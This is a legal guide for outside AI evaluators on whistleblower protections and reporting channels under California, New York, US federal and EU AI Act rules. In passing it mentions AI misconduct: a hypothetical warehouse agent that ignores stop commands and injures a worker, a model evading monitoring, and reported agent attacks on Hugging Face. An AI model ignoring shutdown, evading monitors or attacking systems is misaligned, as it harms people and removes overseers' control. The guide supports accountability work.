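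The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* supports Morrison Foerster's narrower reading. It says that evaluation providers are not protected from retaliation for making reports or taking part in government investigations. It calls the term "covered employee" ambiguous, but treats the ambiguity as a question of which of the developer's own employees qualify. It also says that the law does not cover contractors, but that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are really an employee.

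The narrower reading is probably right. The missing words give a tester a reasonable argument for the broader one, but section 1107.1 as a whole reads like a set of duties an employer owes its staff. If a developer sued over a confidential report to the attorney general, a tester could use the broader reading as a defence, but it is too uncertain to rely on when deciding whether to report.

Winning the argument would also provide only limited protection. The prohibition binds only frontier developers, so it would not stop an evaluation firm from dismissing its own tester. The firm itself is not an employee under either reading. SB 53's protected recipients do not include the Office of Emergency Services or the AI Office, and the law does not expressly protect public disclosure.

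The protection is fairly strong for those who qualify. Once an employee shows that their report contributed to the developer's action against them, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. A court can issue an injunction and award attorney's fees.

### California's general whistleblower law

California Labor Code section 1102.5 may help a tester whom SB 53 leaves out. It protects employees in all industries who report to a government agency what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. According to LawAI, such reports can cover violations of SB 53, and an employee can make them to the Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general. SB 53 expressly preserves these rights for employees who are not "covered".

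In *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco* (2013), a California appeal court held that section 1102.5 protects employees who report unlawful activity by third parties as well as by their own employer. An evaluation firm in California should therefore not be able to dismiss a tester for telling the attorney general that a developer published a false system card. However, the section restrains only the tester's employer, so the developer could still end its contract with the firm.

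Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code does not protect independent contractors, which LawAI considers significant because AI companies often use them for safety evaluations. Nor does it protect an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls this second gap the most important. It also warns that companies can neutralise whistleblower statutes through the agreements they require employees to sign. SB 53 partly addresses that problem by barring developers from contracts that prevent covered employees from making disclosures under section 1102.5. But it leaves the maximum state fine for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a large developer, so a lawsuit by the employee is a more serious deterrent.

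In California, what an evaluator finds therefore affects both the reporting route and the protection from retaliation. Section 1102.5 protects an evaluation firm's employee who reports a false statement or a broken framework promise, because both are violations, but state law does not clearly protect the same employee for reporting a dangerous capability that the developer has handled lawfully.

### New York's Labor Law section 740

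The RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause, but New York's general law, Labor Law section 740, covers more people and more kinds of report than California's. It defines "employee" to include former employees and individuals who work as independent contractors for an employer's business and are not employers themselves. It protects reports to a public body about practices that the worker reasonably believes are unlawful or pose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. According to LawAI, SB 53's threshold is much higher, since New York's law can apply to significant harm to one person.

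A self-employed tester whom a developer hires to examine a model in New York has a good claim to protection. Section 740 is already in force and does not require a report of a public danger to cite an AI law, so the tester does not have to wait for the RAISE Act. But if the tester runs a small company and employs an assistant, the developer can argue that the tester is an employer and so falls outside the definition of an employee.

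Employees of evaluation firms have a less obvious claim. Section 740 protects reports about an activity, policy or practice "of the employer", but a tester who reports a developer is reporting the employer's client. The tester could argue that the developer was in effect an employer too, especially if it directed the tester's daily work, but most evaluators try to avoid that sort of control because it would compromise their independence. The evaluation firm itself has no protection because it is not a natural person.

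Under section 740, a worker must generally make a good-faith effort to notify the employer and give it a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem before going to a public body. Exceptions include an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety and cases where the worker reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence. A contractor who wants section 740's protection should therefore raise the concern with the developer in writing first, unless an exception clearly applies. Section 740 covers retaliation and does not generally release workers from confidentiality agreements, so the contractor would still need a separate defense to a trade-secret claim.

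### Federal trade-secret immunity

Section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the US Code gives individuals immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local government official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not depend on employment, so it can protect an evaluation firm's staff and independent contractors.

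Whether the immunity applies depends on what the tester reports. If a tester confidentially sends the California attorney general evidence that a developer misreported its test results, the immunity should apply, because the recipient is a state official and the evidence concerns a suspected violation of SB 53. A warning about a dangerous but lawful capability does not qualify, because it reports no violation. An incident report may not qualify either, since a critical safety incident can happen without anyone breaking the law. The tester would do better to explain which duty the developer may have breached, for example by failing to report the incident.

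The immunity probably does not cover a report to the AI Office, because "federal, state or local" most naturally refers to American governments. An evaluator in San Francisco could therefore have immunity for sending a document to California officials but not for sending it to the AI Office.

Section 1833(b) also refers only to trade-secret law, so a developer could still sue for breach of the confidentiality agreement. American courts sometimes refuse, on grounds of public policy, to enforce such agreements against people who report lawbreaking to the authorities, but an evaluator cannot count on this. The immunity applies to "an individual", so it may not protect an evaluation firm. It does not protect against the loss of a job or contract, and it does not excuse unlawful access to the information. The evaluator should mark the report confidential and send only what is needed to show the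 suspected violation.

Some evaluators may have another federal route if the developer has misled its investors. The AI Whistleblower Initiative notes that insiders in the United States may qualify for protection under the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which requires a separate procedure, and that they do not automatically forfeit this protection by reporting to the AI Office. Evaluators should get legal advice on this before filing anywhere.

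### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Congress has considered but not passed a federal law written for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The bill was still in committee in 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*. If both houses don't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

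The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) is partly a response to restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements at AI companies. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter from 22 groups backing the bill. Workers could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and those who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. As introduced, the bill covers both employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger.

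This would cover self-employed testers and dangers that break no law, both of which California leaves out. It would help an evaluation firm less, because a firm is not an individual worker and has no job to be reinstated to. The recipients that LegisLetter lists do not include the AI Office or state authorities, so an evaluator might be protected for telling Congress about a finding but not for filing California's public incident form.

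### Protection by type of evaluator

The table applies to truthful reports made in confidence to the relevant authority. Federal trade-secret immunity may also protect any individual who reports a suspected violation to an American official.

| Evaluator | EU (AI Act and Whistleblower Directive) | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation firm | Not a reporter itself; protected through an individual reporter connected with it, where relevant | None under SB 53 or section 1102.5 | None under section 740 |
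| Evaluation firm's employee | Yes, for reports of breaches | SB 53 unlikely to apply; section 1102.5 protects reports of violations, but only against the employee's own firm | Doubtful, because the practice is the client's and not the employer's |
| Self-employed tester working for a developer | Yes, for reports of breaches | None, unless a court treats the tester as an employee | Yes, including for public dangers, if the tester is not also an employer |
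| Researcher with free access under the Code | Arguable under the directive; signatories also promise not to retaliate, on certain conditions | None against the developer | None against the developer |
| Researcher using only the public product | Probably none | None against the developer | None against the developer |
| Government tester | Yes for EU civil servants, except for classified information | Depends mainly on the rules for public employees | Depends mainly on the rules for public employees |
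| Evaluator working outside the EU under a non-EU contract | May report, but probably has no protection from retaliation | As above, if California law governs the employment | As above, if New York law applies to the work |

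## Getting a finding to regulators through the developer

Most evaluators can tell the developer about a finding without breaching a confidentiality agreement, because the confidential information is the developer's own. The developer may then have a duty to pass the finding on, through a Model Report in the EU, a transparency report or internal-use summary in California and New York, or an incident report.

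An evaluator that reports through the developer depends on the company it is criticising to describe the problem to regulators accurately and on time. Written notice reduces that dependence because it records when the developer learned of the problem and how the evaluator described it.

### When the Code requires outside evaluators

Under the Code, a signatory must include outside evaluators in the full risk assessment it carries out before putting a model with systemic risk on the market. This requirement applies to each systemic risk separately, so a company may need outsiders to test a model's hacking ability but not its usefulness for biological weapons. The requirement does not apply to models the company uses only in-house.

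The exemption for models comparable to one already shown to be safe is narrow. The new model must score no higher than the older "safe reference model" on benchmarks of general ability and of the ability relevant to the risk, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. A new flagship model will rarely qualify. The older model loses its status if there are reasonable grounds to believe that its own risks are unacceptable, and the developer then has six months to find another reference model or complete the assessments it skipped. An evaluator who finds a serious flaw in an old model should therefore ask whether the developer has relied on that model to exempt a newer one.

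A signatory that cannot find a qualified evaluator must show that it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must also explain the lack of an evaluator in its Model Report and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free from the developer's control in reaching conclusions, including through contractual safeguards. An evaluation firm that earns most of its income from one developer might not meet this definition. The definition also helps evaluators in negotiations, because a developer that insists on approving an evaluator's conclusions weakens its claim that the evaluator was independent.

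These commitments bind only signatories, which include most of the best-known American developers. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek is on the European Commission's list. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chapter's chairs say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. Each large company that doesn't sign therefore noticeably reduces the commitments' coverage.

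### What the AI Office receives in the Model Report

A signatory's Model Report must include any available reports from its outside evaluators, to the extent that this respects existing confidentiality obligations and leaves the evaluators in control of publishing their findings. The signatory does not have to endorse the reports' contents.

A signatory would struggle to justify withholding an unwelcome report under the confidentiality limit to protect its own secrets. It must already give the AI Office the Model Report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. The limit makes more sense as protection for other people's secrets, such as an evaluator's unpublished test questions. A contract that expressly allows the developer to forward the evaluator's full report would remove most of the doubt.

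The wording on publication implies that evaluators control their own findings, though it does not create a right to publish. This implication is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's published contract excerpts, which require evaluators to get the company's written approval before publishing.

Other parts of the Model Report should reveal a serious finding even if the evaluator's own report is missing. The developer must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and explain how it ran and scored the tests. It must supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, along with any test runs that are material to understanding a risk. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The developer must also state whether and how outside evaluators' input informed its decision to proceed. An evaluator who favors delaying a release should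 say so in writing, so that the developer's answer would be misleading if it left this out.

The Code also includes one provision under which evaluators can contact the AI Office directly. A signatory must describe the access and resources it gave its evaluators, or arrange for them to send this information to the office themselves when it submits the Model Report. The provision covers test conditions but not results. It could still help an evaluator who had four days to test a model, since the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

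A weakness of this route is that the AI Office may not see an evaluator's objections until three weeks after the public starts using the model. Any signatory that the office considers to be acting in good faith can take up to 15 extra business days to submit the full Model Report, as long as it sends an interim report first. The interim report must justify the decision to proceed, including any role that evaluators' input played, but it need not contain the evaluators' reports.

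When a finding after release requires an updated Model Report, the signatory has "a reasonable amount of time" to complete the update and must give it to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally. A signatory must also provide an update for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

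### Protection for researchers who test released models

The researchers to whom a signatory gives free access to released models get an explicit promise: the company will not take legal or technical retaliation against them for testing the model or publishing their findings. That should rule out both a lawsuit and a closed account. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, attach five conditions. The researchers must:

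- not intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission;
- not intentionally access or use sensitive or confidential user data in violation of EU law, and handle any they come across properly;
- not deliberately use their access to do anything that seriously endangers the public;
- not use their findings to threaten anyone, although disclosure on a timetable agreed in advance does not count as a threat;
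- follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

The company's published procedure cannot let it delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer period is exceptionally necessary. The Code's example is a finding whose disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk. A company could plausibly use this exception to delay publication of a working method for getting weapons advice from its model, so the researcher should prepare a version that describes the problem without the method.

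A private report to the AI Office is neither testing nor publication, so the promise does not clearly cover it. Still, it would be odd for a company to accept a public report and punish a confidential one. Elsewhere, the Code lists protection for "any person" who gives the authorities information, obtained through work for the signatory, about systemic risks. This wording also fits contracted evaluators, whom the promise about released models does not clearly cover. However, the Code gives this protection only as an example of a healthy risk culture, so a company could argue that it has shown such a culture in other ways.

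Signatories must also help third parties report serious incidents by telling them about any direct reporting channels. These channels can lead to either the company or the authorities, so a company can comply by advertising its own inbox without mentioning the AI Office.

### Transparency reports in California and New York

Under California's SB 53, a large developer must summarise in its transparency report its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A substantially modified version of an existing model also needs a new report. New York will require the same summaries from January 2027.

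Neither law requires the developer to name its evaluators, attach their reports or say whether they agreed with its conclusions. The developer might meet the requirement to describe their involvement with one sentence saying that two outside organisations tested the model for biological risks. The duty to summarise results is more useful, but it covers only assessments under the developer's frontier AI framework. An evaluator should read the framework before starting work and ask for a contract that describes the test as an assessment under it. This would make it harder for the developer to leave out an awkward result by treating it as informal research.

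A developer that redacts its transparency report must keep the unredacted information for five years. The original should therefore still exist if the attorney general investigates later, though this does not help the public.

The basic transparency report, which smaller frontier developers must also publish, has to give people a way to contact the company. For a researcher who has no contract and knows nobody there, this is the obvious place to send a written notice.

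### Confidential summaries of internal use

A company may use a powerful model in-house for months before releasing it, or never release it. California and New York therefore require large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California, the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, and the developer can set a different schedule by notifying the office in writing. In New York, the new office within the Department of Financial Services must agree to any different schedule.

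The words "any assessment" should cover an outside evaluator's work as well as the company's own. If an evaluator finds that an internal model can evade monitoring, this summary may be the only routine way the state learns of the result. But the developer writes the summary, and the evaluator has no right to see it. On the normal schedule, a finding made just after one summary might not be reported until the next, almost three months later.

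### How written notice starts the clock

Incident reports have much shorter deadlines, which depend on what the developer knows. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident. The act does not define discovery, so a company might say it discovered the incident only when it finished its own investigation.

New York's wording leaves less room for delay. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one has. An evaluator's notice with good evidence can supply those facts even if the company disagrees with the evaluator's conclusion. The act does not specify which period applies if both could, but it should be the one that ends first. Otherwise, a company could avoid the second deadline by putting off its determination.

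In both states, a developer must also tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering that an incident could imminently kill or seriously injure someone. That authority can be the police or a public safety agency rather than the office that receives ordinary incident reports.

Under the Code, the clock starts when a signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident, and suspecting with reasonable likelihood that the model caused the harm is enough. The deadline then depends on the type of harm:

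- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

The Code allows exceptions in exceptional circumstances. Companies that have not signed it must still report serious incidents "without undue delay" under Article 55 of the AI Act, which does not specify a number of days.

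The evaluator should write a notice that gives the developer little reason to ask for more time. It should cover when the incident happened, what harm it caused, which model was involved and how the evaluator knows. The evaluator should also quote the legal definition and match the facts to each part of it, because the state incident forms include a question about why an event qualifies. For the EU, the evaluator can follow the Commission's template for serious incidents, published in November 2025 according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. If people are still at risk, the evaluator should say so in the first line of the notice.

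The evaluator should send the notice to the contact named in the contract and to the developer's safety or security team, and ask for an acknowledgement. A company could argue that an email to a sales representative did not make it aware of the finding. Large developers will have to give New York three named contacts, but the state will not publish their details.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI agent runs the lifting equipment in a Rotterdam warehouse. On Friday 26 February 2027, it ignores stop commands from the warehouse and the developer, and seriously injures a worker. The developer is a large company that has signed the Code, and its model is used in California and New York. An outside evaluator studying the agent examines its logs, concludes that the company lost control of the model, and sends the developer the evidence at 10:00 on Monday 1 March.

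This should be a critical safety incident in both California and New York, because a loss of control caused bodily injury. Neither state's definition requires the injury to happen in that state, and Morrison Foerster notes that SB 53 may apply beyond California, though a developer might contest this. In the EU it is a serious incident because it seriously harmed a person's health.

The table lists the deadlines on the assumption that the notice is sufficient to trigger them all. It also includes the Code's deadlines for other kinds of harm, for comparison.

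| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 24-hour rule in both states | Discovering that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Tuesday 2 March, 10:00 |
| Code: critical infrastructure | Awareness of the model's involvement | Wednesday 3 March |
| New York: 72 hours | Facts that support a reasonable belief | Thursday 4 March, 10:00 |
| Code: cybersecurity breach | Awareness of the model's involvement | Saturday 6 March |
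| Code: death | Awareness of the model's involvement | Thursday 11 March |
| Code: serious harm to health | Awareness of the model's involvement | Tuesday 16 March |
| California: 15 days | Discovery of the incident | Tuesday 16 March |

The developer therefore has to report to New York by Thursday 4 March and to California and the AI Office by Tuesday 16 March. If the same agent is still running other warehouses and will not shut down, the 24-hour rule also applies, and the developer must warn a suitable authority by Tuesday morning. If the worker dies on Wednesday 3 March, the Code's 10-day deadline becomes relevant, and the developer should report by 11 March to be safe, because it has known about its model's involvement since Monday.

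Suppose the developer disputes the evaluator's analysis and does not accept until Monday 15 March that it lost control. On its own reading of "discovery", it has until 30 March to tell California. That argument is much weaker in New York, because the evaluator's logs probably gave the developer grounds for a reasonable belief on 1 March, in which case the deadline passed on 4 March. It is also weak under the Code, because the developer could hardly deny after reading the logs that its model was involved.

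The Code also requires follow-up reports. If the developer files its first report on 16 March and has not resolved the incident, it must send an update by 13 April and at least every four weeks after that. It must send a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. In California and New York, a developer that learns more after its first report may amend it but does not have to.

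### How the route fails

A developer can stop an incident report by deciding that the event does not qualify. None of the laws requires it to tell the evaluator about this decision or explain it. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so an evaluator cannot use a records request to find out whether the developer filed one.

The AI Act's uncertain scope makes such disputes more likely. OpenAI filed a report that the Act may not have required, according to Hennis (2026) in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. But the company filed no formal report about another incident, known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office already knew about RubyGems and was in contact with the company. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident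 Reporting* that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Other lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents at all, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

If an incident happens during development, the developer may rely on the Act's exclusion for research and testing before release. In response, the evaluator's notice can cite *Recital 115* on ai-act-law.eu, which describes a duty to report when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. A recital helps interpret the law but does not override its articles, so this may not settle the matter. The evaluator can also point out that, as act legal explains, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. An unsure developer therefore has less to lose by filing, though act legal doubts whether the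 principle will hold in practice.

A developer can also report selectively. In its transparency report, it might mention that outside evaluators took part but give only the average score, omitting the one test in which the model gave dangerous help. The ban on misleading statements limits this, but an incomplete summary is harder to challenge than a false one. In the EU, the AI Office should receive the detailed results, but only if the developer accepts that they are relevant to a systemic risk. Findings delivered only in a meeting or a slide deck are easier to omit, because there may be no "available report" to include.

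Redaction is mainly a problem in public documents. The Code lets developers redact the public summary of a Model Report in much the same way that California and New York let them redact transparency reports. A reader may then learn that an evaluator tested a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, but not that the model succeeded.

The authorities do not have to accept what a developer chooses to tell them. According to Euronews reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their agents' attacks were insufficient, and it sent both companies requests for information on subjects that included external evaluation. However, those attacks were already public, and the office would have no particular reason to ask about a finding it had never heard of.

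### What to agree in advance

An evaluator has the most bargaining power before signing a contract, particularly if the developer needs an independent assessment to comply with the Code. The most valuable term is permission to send the evaluator's own report, in confidence, to named authorities: the AI Office, California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services, and New York's new office. With that permission, the evaluator can file directly if the developer does not. A clause might read:

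> If the Evaluator notifies the Developer in writing of an event it reasonably believes is reportable, the Developer will reply within 48 hours and state whether it will report the event and why. The Evaluator may send its notice and supporting evidence in confidence to the authorities named in this agreement, whatever the Developer decides.

The 48-hour limit leaves a day before New York's deadline. For an imminent danger, the contract should let the evaluator contact the authorities immediately.

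The evaluator should next ask for a right to publish. The Code's limit of 30 business days for researchers with access to released models is a reasonable starting point, and a developer that has signed the Code will find it awkward to call the same period unworkable for a contractor. If the developer wants longer for details that would help an attacker, the evaluator can ask to publish its main conclusion on time and the details later.

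The contract should also require the developer to attach the evaluator's full report to the Model Report, and to show the evaluator any description of its work before publishing it. An evaluator who sees a draft system card can point out an error while it is still easy to fix. If the developer publishes the error anyway, it will have trouble arguing that it acted in good faith.

An evaluator can also ask the developer to put these promises in its frontier AI framework, which must already describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer and based mainly on the Code, has a section on independent external assessors where such a promise would fit. If the developer breaks a contract, the evaluator has a private claim but may not be able to afford to pursue it. But if a large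 developer's framework promises to forward evaluators' reports to the authorities, failing to do so violates state law, and the attorney general can seek a penalty.

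## Choosing a route to the EU AI Office

An evaluator who does not want to rely on the developer can take a finding to the AI Office directly. The office has three formal channels: a whistleblower tool, a complaints form open to everyone, and a complaints procedure for companies that build on general-purpose models. An evaluator can also approach a member of the AI Act's scientific panel or write to the office. The office has the same powers over a model however it learns of a problem.

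### The whistleblower tool

For most people who test models under contract, the whistleblower tool is the best route. It accepts anonymous reports about general-purpose models, and the office has committed to replying.

The European Commission requires users of the tool to be "professionally connected" to a developer. Its FAQ, as quoted by Creatives Unite, includes self-employed collaborators in this group, so a freelance tester hired by a developer qualifies on the plain wording.

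Those answers do not mention an evaluation firm's employees. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) reads the Commission's documents more broadly, as covering anyone who learned the information in a professional context, including contractors and suppliers. This reading is more convincing now that the Whistleblower Directive, which covers contractors' staff, applies to reports under the AI Act. A tester at an evaluation firm can use the tool with reasonable confidence, but the firm itself can't because the tool is for individuals.

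Researchers without a contract have a weaker claim. One who has free access to a model under the Code of Practice has at least applied to the developer and accepted its conditions, which is arguably a professional connection. Someone who tests a chatbot through an ordinary subscription probably has no such connection and is unlikely to know much about the developer's internal practices, which are the tool's main subject. According to AIWI, the office advises people on whether the channel suits them, so a researcher in doubt can describe how they got access and ask before sending the finding.

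The Commission invites information about internal practices that may violate the AI Act and about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* adds that the channel accepts reports about the internal governance of AI companies. A tester can therefore report a dangerous capability without proving that the developer has broken a rule. But the directive protects only reports of breaches, so a tester who reports a danger that breaks no law must rely on anonymity for protection.

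#### Staying anonymous

The AI Office's reporting tool lets people upload documents, write in any official EU language, and answer the office's questions through a secure inbox without giving a name. AIWI says that three dedicated staff members receive all reports and that the office needs a person's consent before sharing their identifying information with third parties. AIWI wrote this when the tool opened in November 2025, before anyone could judge how well these policies worked in practice.

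The evidence can identify the reporter. If a developer gave an early version of a model to two firms and only one tested it for hacking ability, the developer will know which firm made the report if the AI Office asks about that test. The tester can reduce this risk by removing codenames, document properties and distinctive test questions, and by marking which facts the office can safely mention to the developer. The tester should also check the inbox regularly, since the office has no other way to ask an anonymous reporter questions.

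#### Response times

The office aims to confirm receipt within seven working days and to decide within 14 working days whether it is competent to handle the case, according to Pingen. It should give feedback on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances.

Suppose a tester files a report on Monday 1 March 2027. If the periods run from that day, the office should confirm receipt by 10 March and decide by 19 March whether it is competent to handle the report. The tester should get feedback by the beginning of June, or by the beginning of September in exceptional cases. A developer could release the model and replace it with a new one in that time. The office can act before it gives feedback, so a tester who knows the planned release date should put it at the top of the report.

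### The complaints tool

Anyone, including an evaluation firm, can use the AI Act's complaints tool. The tool's legal basis is Article 85 of the act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* (2024). Under it, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, which checks whether products on the market follow the rules. The authority must take complaints into account in its supervision. The AI Office is the market surveillance authority for some AI systems.

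This tool is for complaints about AI systems. A system is a product that people use, such as a chatbot, and a model is the trained component inside it. The tool would otherwise be the natural route for an evaluation organisation, but the European Commission excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which most evaluators' findings concern.

The AI Office supervises only some AI systems. The AI Omnibus, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), gives it exclusive responsibility for systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot or coding agent. There are exceptions for certain regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and some systems from financial institutions and from police and border authorities. The office is also responsible for AI systems built into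 very large online platforms and search engines, which include YouTube, LinkedIn and Google Search, according to the trade publication PPC Land. If a Dutch company builds a recruitment tool on another company's model, a complaint about the tool would normally go to a Dutch authority.

#### When a concern is about a system

An evaluator can properly use the complaints tool if the product breaks a rule outside Articles 53 to 55. Because the AI Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk systems, the main candidates for now are Article 5, which bans certain practices, and Article 50, which requires transparency towards users.

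A complaint that a developer's companion chatbot manipulates lonely teenagers into harming themselves is about a system, because Article 5 bans systems that cause significant harm through manipulative techniques or by exploiting vulnerabilities such as age. A complaint that a developer's telephone agent does not tell callers it is an AI is also about a system, since Article 50 normally requires this disclosure. But if the same developer's chatbot gives useful help with a biological weapon, neither article clearly applies. This is a systemic risk of the model, which the developer must deal with under Article 55, and the complaints tool does not cover such risks.

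Calling a model a "chatbot" does not avoid the exclusion. The office would probably reply that the complaint was outside the tool's scope, and the evaluator would have given up anonymity for nothing. An evaluator with a genuine complaint about a system can still attach results that bear on the model. The same office is responsible for both and, according to the European Commission's *Recital 162*, can investigate developers of general-purpose models on its own initiative.

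The form asks for the country where the incident occurred, a question better suited to consumer complaints than to laboratory test results. An evaluator should explain how the product is available in the EU and where the testing took place. The complainant receives a reference number after submitting the form. The office will also tell the complainant if the complaint is outside its remit, and it asks for consent before referring it to a national authority.

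Complainants cannot stay anonymous, and Article 85 does not itself protect them from retaliation. The Whistleblower Directive may protect those who learned of the breach through their work. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) asks the Commission to strengthen the protection of third parties who give it information about AI systems.

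### The downstream-provider channel

The only formal procedure for complaining about breaches of Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act is for downstream providers, who have a right to complain under Article 89(2). To use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), they email a completed, signed form. The complaint must explain why the complainant is a downstream provider and give enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged infringement. The Commission has committed to examining it.

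#### Could an evaluator qualify?

An evaluation firm clearly qualifies if it provides its own AI system that integrates a general-purpose model, such as the software some firms sell to monitor other companies' AI agents. It can then complain about the developer of that model. The firm doesn't need to be large or to charge for the product. The definitions reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89* cover systems that a provider supplies free of charge under its own name.

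A firm that only tests models has a much weaker argument for being a downstream provider, based on its test software. Evaluators often use a general-purpose model to write test questions or grade answers. The AI Act treats a company as a provider if it puts a system into service under its own name, and under Article 3(11) putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A firm in Paris that built an automated grader on a developer's model could therefore claim to be a downstream provider even if nobody else used the grader.

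The Commission could answer that Article 2(6) excludes systems that exist solely for scientific research and development, as many evaluation tools do. A firm that does commercial assessments might dispute that its tools fit that description. But the Commission says the channel is for companies with systems built on general-purpose models, and its staff may not accept that a grading script is such a system. The argument is worth making only if the firm has no better route and does not mind identifying itself.

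Releasing a token product just to qualify is a bad idea. The firm would take on a provider's duties under the AI Act, and the developer's terms for testers may forbid commercial use of the model. Qualifying also would not release the firm from the confidentiality agreement under which it obtained the finding.

Article 89(2) does not expressly require the complainant to use the model it complains about. A company that builds on one developer's model might therefore try to complain about another's. This is untested, and a complaint about the company's own supplier is much easier to justify.

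#### Working with a company that qualifies

An evaluator with no product could give its evidence to a company that has one. For example, a hospital software firm that relies on a model has an interest in whether the model's developer took the required safety measures, and could file a complaint with the evaluator's published report attached. This works for findings on released models. An evaluator should not give a software company confidential results from a testing contract, because the laws that protect reports to authorities do not normally cover disclosures to another business.

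The downstream provider also takes a risk by complaining. PPC Land reports that the developer can get access to the complaint file to defend itself, and that the Commission keeps personal data for 10 years after closing the file. A small company may be reluctant to accuse a supplier its product depends on.

### The scientific panel

The AI Act's scientific panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert about a model without identifying a breach. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel needs reason to suspect that a general-purpose model either poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. An alert therefore suits a dangerous capability that the developer has handled lawfully, which evaluators find hard to report elsewhere. The panel could also send one if an evaluator showed that a model below the computing threshold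 was as capable as models above it.

Outsiders cannot issue an alert or require the panel to consider one. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026, and Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) shows that at least a simple majority of them must approve each alert. If all 60 seats are filled, that means at least 31 votes, so an expert persuaded by an evaluator would still need the support of 30 colleagues.

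#### Bringing evidence to a member

The European Commission publishes the panel members' names, biographies and declarations of interest, so an evaluator can look for someone with the right expertise. The members include Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, and Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI. Both organisations test developers' models. Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the Code's safety chapter, are also on the panel. An evaluator who doesn't know a suitable member could write to the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

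Members must be independent of developers and may not seek or take instructions from anyone, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The evaluator should therefore present the evidence and let the member decide what to do with it. A member may have a conflict of interest if their own organisation does paid work for the developer, and the declarations can help the evaluator spot this.

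The most useful thing to send is a short note that the member could turn into an alert. An alert must include the developer's point of contact, the relevant facts and the reasons for the warning. An evaluator's note should cover these and add:

- the exact version of the model, the test conditions and the steps needed to repeat the result;
- how people in the EU can get access to the model, and why the harm could affect the EU as a whole;
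- what the evaluator has told the developer, and how the developer replied.

Panel members must keep secret what they learn in their work for the panel, but an email to a professor who sits on it may not count as a report to an authority under the Whistleblower Directive. A tester bound by a confidentiality agreement should therefore use the whistleblower tool and ask the AI Office to consult the panel. An evaluator with a published result can write to a member freely.

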